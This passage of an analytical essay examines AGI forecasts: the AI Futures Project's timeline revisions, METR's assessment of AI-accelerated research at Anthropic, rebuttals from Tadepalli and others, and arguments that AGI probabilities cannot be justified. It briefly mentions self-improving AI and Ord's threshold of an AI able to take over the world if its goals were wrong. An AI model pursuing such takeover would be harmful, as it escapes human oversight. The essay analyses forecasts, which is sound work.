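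The simple formula roughly shows which of Kokotajlo's changes mattered most. From a three-hour horizon, his old settings imply a wait of 60 months and his new ones 37.5. His shorter doubling time, $r$, for which METR had new measurements, accounts for about 16 months of the difference. Lowering the requirement, $D$, from three years to one accounts for about six, but no measurement showed that one year was the better requirement.

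### An uncertain finish line

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an AC. An AI could complete well-specified tasks that take a year and still depend on engineers to decide what to build or to notice that a specification was wrong. Extrapolating the horizon would then predict when AI would reach a given task length, but would not show that companies could do without their engineers by that date.

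They added two methods. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. This gives

$$5\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right)\approx 21\text{ months},$$

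or May 2028.

The endpoint is clearer here, because an AC by definition does nearly all the coding, but the current uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who valued AI most were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, employees' answers averaged 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between widely differing sources. Assuming his other two estimates were right, a true August figure of 1.2 would put the AC's arrival in May 2029, and a figure of 1.04 would put it in spring 2030.

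Kokotajlo's doubling time also relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose average estimate of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues. They argue that employees who overestimate uplift by a constant amount would not distort the trend much. That may be true, but the overestimate could also grow if employees become more enthusiastic about a new tool.

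In the other method, the forecasters extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue as its models become more capable, and guess how much it would be earning when it first achieved an AC. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. The forecasters expected this to slow, and their median estimate for current growth was five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, and nobody knows how much revenue an AC would bring in.

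Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him about the same date. I would expect some agreement anyway, because the same person chose the inputs and the same model turned them into dates. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, apart from Lifland, who had seen the simple uplift model's result before setting his uplift inputs. They also acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement therefore justifies slightly more confidence, but much less than three independent measurements would.

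After adjusting the model's output for what they thought it left out, the three gave these dates for the AC.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Grading the scenario

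Because AI 2027 is detailed, its authors can also compare the pace of real events with the scenario's. In April 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they put the figure at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They calculated that at 75%, the AC would arrive in mid-2027.

Some of the scenario's details were accurate or close. Its section on early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation", and coding agents did become widely used and very profitable around then. It put China's best models about six months behind the American leader, and one capability index showed a gap of about four months. But as far as the forecasters knew, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described. AI companies' security was probably also worse than in the scenario. The biggest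 error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, which is weak evidence of how fast the technology is improving.

When the overall percentage stood at 65%, the forecasters' estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. This was the measure furthest behind, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction were much closer to schedule. Lifland and colleagues say they have since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting date, so part of the gap reflects a wrong starting point. The gap still matters more than the overall percentage, because the scenario's next stage depends on AI research speeding itself up.

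### What the revisions are evidence of

Lifland's median moved from 2030 in April 2025 to early 2032, then to mid-2030, and then to January 2030 by August 2026. It ended almost exactly where it started, although the first date was for the slightly stronger milestone. The changes in between could mean that he was following the evidence, or that he had no firm estimate to begin with.

A forecaster who gives an 80% interval of several years should expect to move the median by months as evidence comes in, so revision alone is not a fault. But a consistent forecaster can't predict the direction of the next move, because anyone who knew it would be earlier should move the date now. These forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which is reassuring. In November, after METR measured AI-driven research at Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved them earlier for the third time in a row. Three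 moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is only a weak sign that the forecasters have been reacting too slowly.

They also did not switch to uplift merely because it gave a convenient answer. One of them had already written, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that a solid uplift trend would be "significantly better than the METR trend". However, in the August update they changed what they were predicting. They now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas earlier they had not agreed on whether to allow for government intervention. Some of the difference between an old date and a new one may therefore come from this change.

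The disagreement among the three is harder to explain as a response to evidence. They share a model, read the same data and discuss it with each other, yet Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart. That gap is larger than Kokotajlo's biggest revision in 2026 up to August, which was about 18 months. The forecast therefore depends more on which of them makes it than on several months of rapid progress in AI. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that the two men's AGI forecasts had not converged as the predicted dates approached, and one of the forecasters replied that this was causing him increasing "angst".

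Waiting may settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland better than discussion has. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that no AC would exist at the end of April 2030, and Lifland gave nearly 50%, so if none exists then, the result would favour Lifland's forecast by almost five to one. But both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so if a government does, the result won't test either man's date.

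## METR's measurement of AI-driven research at Anthropic

The November revision of the AI 2027 dates followed a measurement that METR published on 5 November 2026. Earlier evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research had come mainly from staff surveys and companies' own accounts. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outsiders studied Anthropic's internal records and tried to measure the effect of this speedup on the company's models.

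### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, at a level equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary by Bot Mutiny, reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores that Anthropic gave it.

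Those scores were on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking into account evidence it could not publish as well, METR judged that overall progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

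The confidence interval applies to only one way of doing the analysis. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. An estimate of 1.4 means Anthropic made about five months more progress over the year than it would have at its old pace, while 1.9 means about eleven months more.

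Unreleased models made the acceleration easier to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace was steady apart from one jump, at Mythos. That argument is hard to defend once the internal models are included, and adding the latest ones raised an earlier estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but called this substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The guess matters because people can also speed up progress by finding better training methods without AI's help, and benchmark scores don't show whether they did. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong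 evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### How feedback makes the date harder to estimate

METR's result would make AGI easier to date if nothing else changed, because it would replace a guess about the pace $r$ with a measurement. But if AI is causing the acceleration, the pace will keep changing. A forecaster then has to know how strongly each advance speeds up the next, and how much harder the next is to find once researchers have made the easy discoveries.

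Suppose a block of progress that used to take a year now takes six months. The table shows the wait if each later block takes slightly less or more time than the one before.

| Time for each block, compared with the last | 10 blocks remain | 20 blocks remain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% shorter | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
| The same | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10% longer | 8 years | 29 years |

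Starting from METR's lower figure of 1.4 would lengthen every wait in the table by about 43%. With 20 blocks left, the wait is more than six times as long if each block takes 10% longer than the last instead of 10% less time. An error in the feedback that would be hard to notice over a few months can therefore change the wait far more than the difference between METR's highest and lowest headline figures. METR's estimate of the present pace sets the length of the first block but gives little information about later ones.

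*Updates from METR report* (Tom Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson concludes that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, because an improvement in models equal to about two years of past progress added a surprising amount of labour.

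He changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless unless compute grows faster too. But this doesn't test the milder view that a compute shortage will stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific ones.

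Davidson argues that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should conclude that research effort yields more progress than they thought (his third stage), unless Anthropic also sharply increased something else, such as hiring or compute for experiments. He thinks an accelerating loop has become more likely but that it "could still go either way."

### Cotra's naive extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra published her response, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the next day. She had taken no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

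If larger training runs and better algorithms normally contribute equally to growth in effective compute, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double that growth while training compute grows at its usual rate. Cotra used a factor of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its cause.

Researchers need computing power for experiments and their own time. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so finding improvements two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra therefore raised her estimate to about ten times as much labour, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed, but warned that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff had informally reported an uplift of about twelve.

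At that rate, researchers do roughly a year's work in a month. If their work produces better AI, which speeds them up further, the acceleration compounds. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" of this process reaches superintelligence within a year. It is naive because it assumes that this feedback loop keeps strengthening, which one year's average cannot establish.

She also thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the highest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" this condition.

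### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

Five days after METR's report came out, the forecasters behind AI 2027 replaced the dates they had given in August. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives about the same number. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

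The forecasters now focused on two later milestones. An AI is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) if a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human team and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of an SAR before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

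They tried several ways of dating the SAR.

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the extra uplift from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
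| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the existing model that show a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |

The last method, which gives the earliest date, is questionable. A forecaster who gave an outcome less than a 4% chance and then saw a noisy measurement of it would normally expect the true value to be somewhat lower than the measurement. Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 treats the measurement as exact. If instead the model was wrong, the runs that happen to match may also be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had failed but could not reach strong conclusions.

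They also tried requiring both a 1.2-fold acceleration in May and the 1.7-fold acceleration in November. As the table of blocks would suggest, this extra estimate of the past pace changed the forecast. It moved the model's dates later, because it implied slower growth in AI's contribution than most of the matching runs had.

The other methods don't need the old model, and the first is rather conservative in assuming no further acceleration. But they all use data from one company. Their agreement is good evidence that Anthropic's recent trends imply an SAR in 2027, but much weaker evidence that those trends will continue.

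By the new estimate, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In April, the same forecasters had estimated it at only 17% of the scenario's figure. AI may have improved that quickly, but such a large change in the estimate over seven months also suggests that nobody has been measuring AI's contribution well.

Other people have changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who in 2022 gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040, now predicts very rapid progress very soon.

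### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings. By 22 November he had become less comfortable with it, and in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) he argued that people were revising their timelines too quickly.

He objects that evidence about AI research is not evidence about all other work. The AI Futures Model treats the step from an SAR to TED-AI as more AI research, so anything that speeds up research brings both closer. But many people who expect AGI late think that step requires data from other fields, which a faster AI researcher cannot simply produce. METR measured well-specified tasks and called the link to wider real-world ability uncertain. The objection seems right, and it considerably weakens the forecast for TED-AI but not the one for an SAR.

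Tadepalli's next objection does apply to the SAR. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which twice the trend level of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. A company whose researchers have become more productive should want to give them more compute, so Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably gave its researchers more.

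In that case AI would still indirectly cause the extra experiments. But Anthropic has to buy or rent chips to run them, and the chip industry can't expand supply as fast as a company can copy software. A gain that depends on more chips is therefore less likely to compound within a year.

He also doubts the reported uplift. The figure of twelve came from informal Slack polls in which employees clicked on emoji. If a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, working seven times as fast is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. Even a factor of seven, which he had used in his own explainer, would therefore imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. Cotra's factor of ten would raise that to 99%.

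A company that would make that trade would already be close to having an SAR. Yet METR reported that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Tadepalli is right to find the figure hard to believe, though it could be consistent with METR's report if the remaining 2% were the people whose judgement matters most.

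When OpenAI asked its researchers directly about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, this implies that the newest AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. The question leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's researchers may work differently from Anthropic's, but neither seems likely to raise the speedup from 1.3 times to ten times.

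METR's earlier work supports caution about surveys. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its framing and small sample, and partly because people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions.

Cotra calculated the uplift needed to double progress, while Tadepalli used a survey of uplift to calculate how much progress it could explain. Multiplying his 1.12 by the 1.24 from more experiments gives about 1.4, which matches METR's estimate for all developers but is well below 1.9. Tadepalli expects that AI's true contribution was somewhat higher than the survey implies, so he does not need the lower figure to be exactly right. Still, much of the dispute depends on which of METR's two figures is closer to the truth. If the lower one is, and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is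 about 1.3, the top of the range that Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected for this year.

Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models have nearly caught up with the public models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Many people, including him, had expected those two companies to stay ahead because they had better models to help with their research. DeepMind's results on automating research also look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. This counts against the idea that AI assistance now decides which company leads. It counts less against compounding in general, because a company can also catch up by spending more on compute or copying what works, and DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

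### Mowshowitz's reading

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. He notes that small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

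He also asks why METR's result surprised so many people, when six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its published report on Claude Opus 5.5. In his view, many of the November revisions corrected forecasters' earlier failure to believe what the companies had said. That would explain why forecasts moved so far in a few days without any sudden change in AI. It would also mean that the revisions don't independently confirm METR's figure.

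### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A forecaster would need this information to estimate the strength of the feedback.

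Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, and the problem is hard to avoid because the most useful evidence about why research is going faster often describes how to speed it up. But outsiders can't tell whether the redacted evidence resolves objections such as Tadepalli's about experiment compute. METR wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so other readers might have reached different conclusions.

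Redaction changed the impression given by an earlier document. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

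There are good reasons to take METR's conclusion seriously. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it could disclose when a finding depended significantly on redacted information. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. The check might have helped with the question about experiments.

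Outsiders can check public models' scores and release dates and follow companies' revenue, but even these measures can mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd observes that the combined revenue growth of leading companies, excluding Google, rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth could accelerate simply because Anthropic came to account for a larger share of the revenue.

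### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Repeating METR's measurement in a year would help less than one might expect. In the table of blocks, if each block were 10% shorter than the one before, the pace would rise from twice the old rate to about 2.5 times after a year. If each were 10% longer, it would fall to about 1.65 times. Both values lie inside METR's present confidence interval, yet with 20 blocks left, the wait would be about four years in the first case and 29 years in the second. The benchmarks are also approaching their maximum scores, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

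Measuring the causes directly would be more useful. Anthropic could let METR publish how fast experiment compute has grown relative to its earlier trend. If it has grown no faster, Tadepalli's main alternative explanation largely fails. Anthropic could also ask its own researchers OpenAI's question, or withhold the newest model from randomly chosen projects for a few weeks and compare their progress with that of other projects. If the projects without the model slowed only slightly, Cotra's factor of ten would be very hard to defend.

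The same assessment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether 1.9 or 1.4 better describes the industry. For TED-AI, it matters more whether models improve as quickly at work that has no automatic score. If an SAR raised benchmark scores rapidly while progress on such work stayed slow, that would support Tadepalli's view that AI research is a separate problem.

The forecasts can be tested at the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development before then. If TED-AI has arrived, the evidence would favour a forecaster who gave it a 65% chance over a sceptic who gave it 5% by 13 to 1. If it has not, the evidence would favour the sceptic by less than 3 to 1.

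## The objection that no probability can be justified

Nearly everyone arguing over METR's report is willing to give odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, though they disagree about what those odds are. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think some probabilities about AI are so poorly justified that governments should ignore them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, not the date of AGI, but several of its arguments, if sound, also count against AGI timelines.

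### What could justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the political principle that a government that restricts what people do owes them reasons they could accept even if they began by disagreeing. A probability used to justify such a restriction therefore has to convince a sceptic. They don't object to extinction forecasts made as academic work or to help private companies. They see three ways to convince a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and the forecaster's own judgement.

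Insurers use induction when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class of similar drivers. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

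Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by deduction, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests.

The remaining way to justify a probability is by judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' explanations and found ordinary speculation. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

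A forecaster who can't explain a probability might still ask to be trusted on their record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply by imagining two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which was better. So someone could exaggerate every remote danger and still have an excellent record.

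The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion that nobody could detect the exaggeration is too strong. The figure of a hundred million comes from adding up scores over all events, most of which are not remote. Suppose we check only the 1% forecasts, and the forecaster has given 1% to 300 independent events that each really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one. The lack of a reference class is a more serious problem, because a good record of forecasting coups and earthquakes is poor evidence that someone can forecast AI and extinction.

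### How much of this applies to dates

AGI's arrival has at least some plausible reference classes. Davidson used several, and the starting values he thought reasonable gave a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. That sixfold range is too wide for pricing insurance, but it does rule out some answers.

When they discuss deduction, Narayanan and Kapoor mention AGI estimates and call assumptions about the brain's computing power far more tenuous than anything in asteroid modelling. The asteroid calculation needs a trend (how often impacts of each size occur) and a threshold (the size that causes a catastrophe), and physics provides evidence for both. AGI forecasters have measured trends in training compute and time horizons, but they have no comparable evidence about the threshold. The objection therefore succeeds against estimates of $D$ but mostly fails against estimates of $r$.

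Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about track records hardly applies to dates, because most probabilities in a timeline are not tiny and many measurable things happen on the way to AGI. Suppose one forecaster gives each milestone on a list a 20% chance of being reached by its stated date, a rival gives each a 50% chance, and AI reaches half of them on time. If the milestones were independent, about fourteen would typically be enough for the results to favour the rival by 20 to 1. Real milestones are not independent, because many depend on the same overall pace of progress, so a fair test would need more than fourteen, though not a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence that a forecaster will do well later.

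A commenter on the essay raised another difficulty, which is worse for forecasts of extinction than for forecasts of AGI. Scientists estimating the risk from asteroids can assume that nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no such neutral baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, and it is unclear how much of that work an extinction forecast should assume. AGI forecasters can use a simpler condition. The AI Futures Project, for example, assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

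Another commenter pointed out that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would be likely to increase existential risk. "Likely" is a probability judgement, so by their own standard it needs a reference class, a theory or a relevant record.

### Ahead in 80% of domains

In 2024 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but were unimpressed, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They write that if they believed such odds for AGI in a more meaningful sense, they would want the world to treat a safe transition to it as a priority. Their objection to AGI forecasts is therefore less to the probability than to how the event is defined.

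Sarma and colleagues discuss a deeper version of this complaint in their RAND report. AI abilities are uneven, so a system may write expert-level code but fail at simple physical reasoning. A system that beats people in 80% of domains could therefore be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains.

A toy calculation shows how misleading the 80% could be. Suppose all work draws on ten abilities, and each kind of job needs a different set of five. A system with eight of the abilities could do only 56 of the 252 kinds of job, or 22%. A ninth ability would raise that to half, and the tenth to all of them. A system that scores 80% may be a year from AGI if developers can add the last two abilities by collecting more data, or decades away if one of them is learning from experience and nobody knows how to build it.

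Sarma and colleagues point out that "expert level at every task" is still a coherent definition even if progress towards it is uneven. That seems right, so uneven progress is a reason to be uncertain about the date but doesn't imply that there is no date.

They also suggest that the field may be in what Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers share no standards for what counts as evidence or which questions to ask. Some participants describe it similarly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, and observe that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. But METR's report on Anthropic led forecasters with quite different dates to revise them in the same direction within days. Tadepalli and Cotra disagreed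 about what the report implied, but both could name measurements that would help settle the matter. Researchers seem to share standards of evidence for how fast AI is progressing, but not for how much further it has to go to reach AGI.

The RAND report needs some care as a source. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of the first draft, and that human reviewers found and removed errors, including references to papers that did not exist. They were confident that any remaining mistakes did not affect their conclusions. The survey dates they give for HLMI and full automation of labor match the surveys, but some of the text around them is wrong:

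- They define HLMI as outperforming people at every task in one place and at "most human professions" in another, and attribute the second wording to the 2023 survey. It comes from Müller and Bostrom.
- They give the gap between the two 2023 dates as both 69 years and "more than 69". It is 69.
- They write that full automation requires economic deployment, although Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore adoption.
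- They repeat Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding that experts predict no differently from non-experts.

None of this affects the point about the 80%, which is a thought experiment. The slips over HLMI illustrate the paper's warning about definitions.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Narayanan and Kapoor went further in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They expect AGI to be neither obvious nor immediately important, unlike the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and which affected the war almost at once.

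Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in every kind of definition of AGI. Some definitions, such as OpenAI's requirement that AI outperform people at most economically valuable work, depend on the AI's effects. In their view, such definitions describe the world more than the system. Whether an AI can replace a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which nobody knows how to observe. Definitions that use tests encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests without being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to recognise AGI only in retrospect.

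The medical example is a weaker objection than it appears. A surgeon who moves abroad and lacks a local licence still has the skill to operate. We can likewise ask what an AI could do if people allowed it to, and Grace and colleagues asked researchers roughly that. The question is meaningful, though the answer may be hard to measure without a real trial.

*AI as Normal Technology*, which the two published in April 2025, sets out the larger argument behind the essay. They accept that AI may transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so it could count as transformative AI under Karnofsky's definition. But they expect this to take decades, because people have to turn models into products, adopt them and then reorganise their work, as factories did when electric power arrived.

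This is also a forecast, based on induction from a reference class of electricity, computers and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that AI may be very different from these technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an imperfect reference class is better than none, but Davidson could defend his estimates in the same way.

Narayanan updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He now treats AGI as a muddle of four separate things: AI that improves itself, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. He thinks none of them implies any of the others. He compares the field to explorers sailing for Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands until they get close and must choose where to land.

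In one sense, he agrees that AGI is already here. He thinks today's models could eventually transform the economy even if they never improved, once people had removed practical barriers such as poor reliability. His team found that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He also allows that his framework may stop working if self-improving AI causes a sudden break with the past.

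Forecasters can adopt this useful division and still give probabilities. The AI Futures Project already gives separate dates for automating coding, automating AI research and matching top experts at nearly everything. Narayanan complains that "recursive self-improvement" could mean anything from automatic tuning to replacing every AI researcher in the world. The phrase is that vague, but a definition such as the Superhuman AI Researcher is less vague because it specifies what a company would give up to keep the system.

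In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) makes a simpler objection. He accepts that AI will be very powerful but sees its development as a continuum, without the distinct point of arrival that others see. A continuum alone doesn't prevent forecasting, since a parent can estimate when a steadily growing child will be five feet tall. AGI is harder to forecast because it has many dimensions, and people disagree about how to weigh them.

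### Acting without a number

People who refuse to give a probability still have to make decisions. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on preparations that would save $10 billion if AGI arrived by 2030 and nothing otherwise. If it cares only about the expected cost, paying makes sense when the chance is above 10%. A minister who declines is therefore acting as if the chance were lower, whatever they say about the impossibility of forecasting. This shows that people can't avoid weighing the outcomes, but not that anyone's weights are right. The refusal to pay also implies only that the minister's probability is below 10%, which is much less information than a full timeline.

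Toby Ord answers the complaint about definitions by arguing that a concept with a vague boundary can still be useful. In his Forethought essay, hikers rope themselves together before they reach a cloud, though they can't say exactly where it begins. Ord and Narayanan reach different conclusions, but both think a single term is useful when the technology is far off and inadequate when it is close. Ord forecasts a more specific event than AGI, the arrival of an AI powerful enough to double the pace of science and to take over the world if its goals were wrong.

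Ord also thinks a wide distribution is an honest way to admit ignorance. He imagines that if Daniel Kokotajlo explained his early-2026 timeline to an intelligent policymaker, the policymaker would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when AGI would come. Ord calls this a pretty good summary, but it omits the probabilities Kokotajlo gave, which were 28% for the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later terms. Someone who said only "nobody knows" would leave listeners free to assume whichever term suited them.

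Even a wide distribution assigns exact probabilities. Ord's median of 2038 commits him to treating arrival by then as just as likely as heads on a fair coin. He has excellent evidence about coins and very little about AGI, but a probability of 50% doesn't reflect that difference in evidence.

### A range in place of a number

Some philosophers deal with this by dropping the assumption that a rational person has one probability for everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a belief as a whole set $P$ of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence. After learning $E$, the person updates every member that did not rule $E$ out:

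$$P(X\mid E)=\{\,p(X\mid E) : p\in P,\ p(E)>0\,\}.$$

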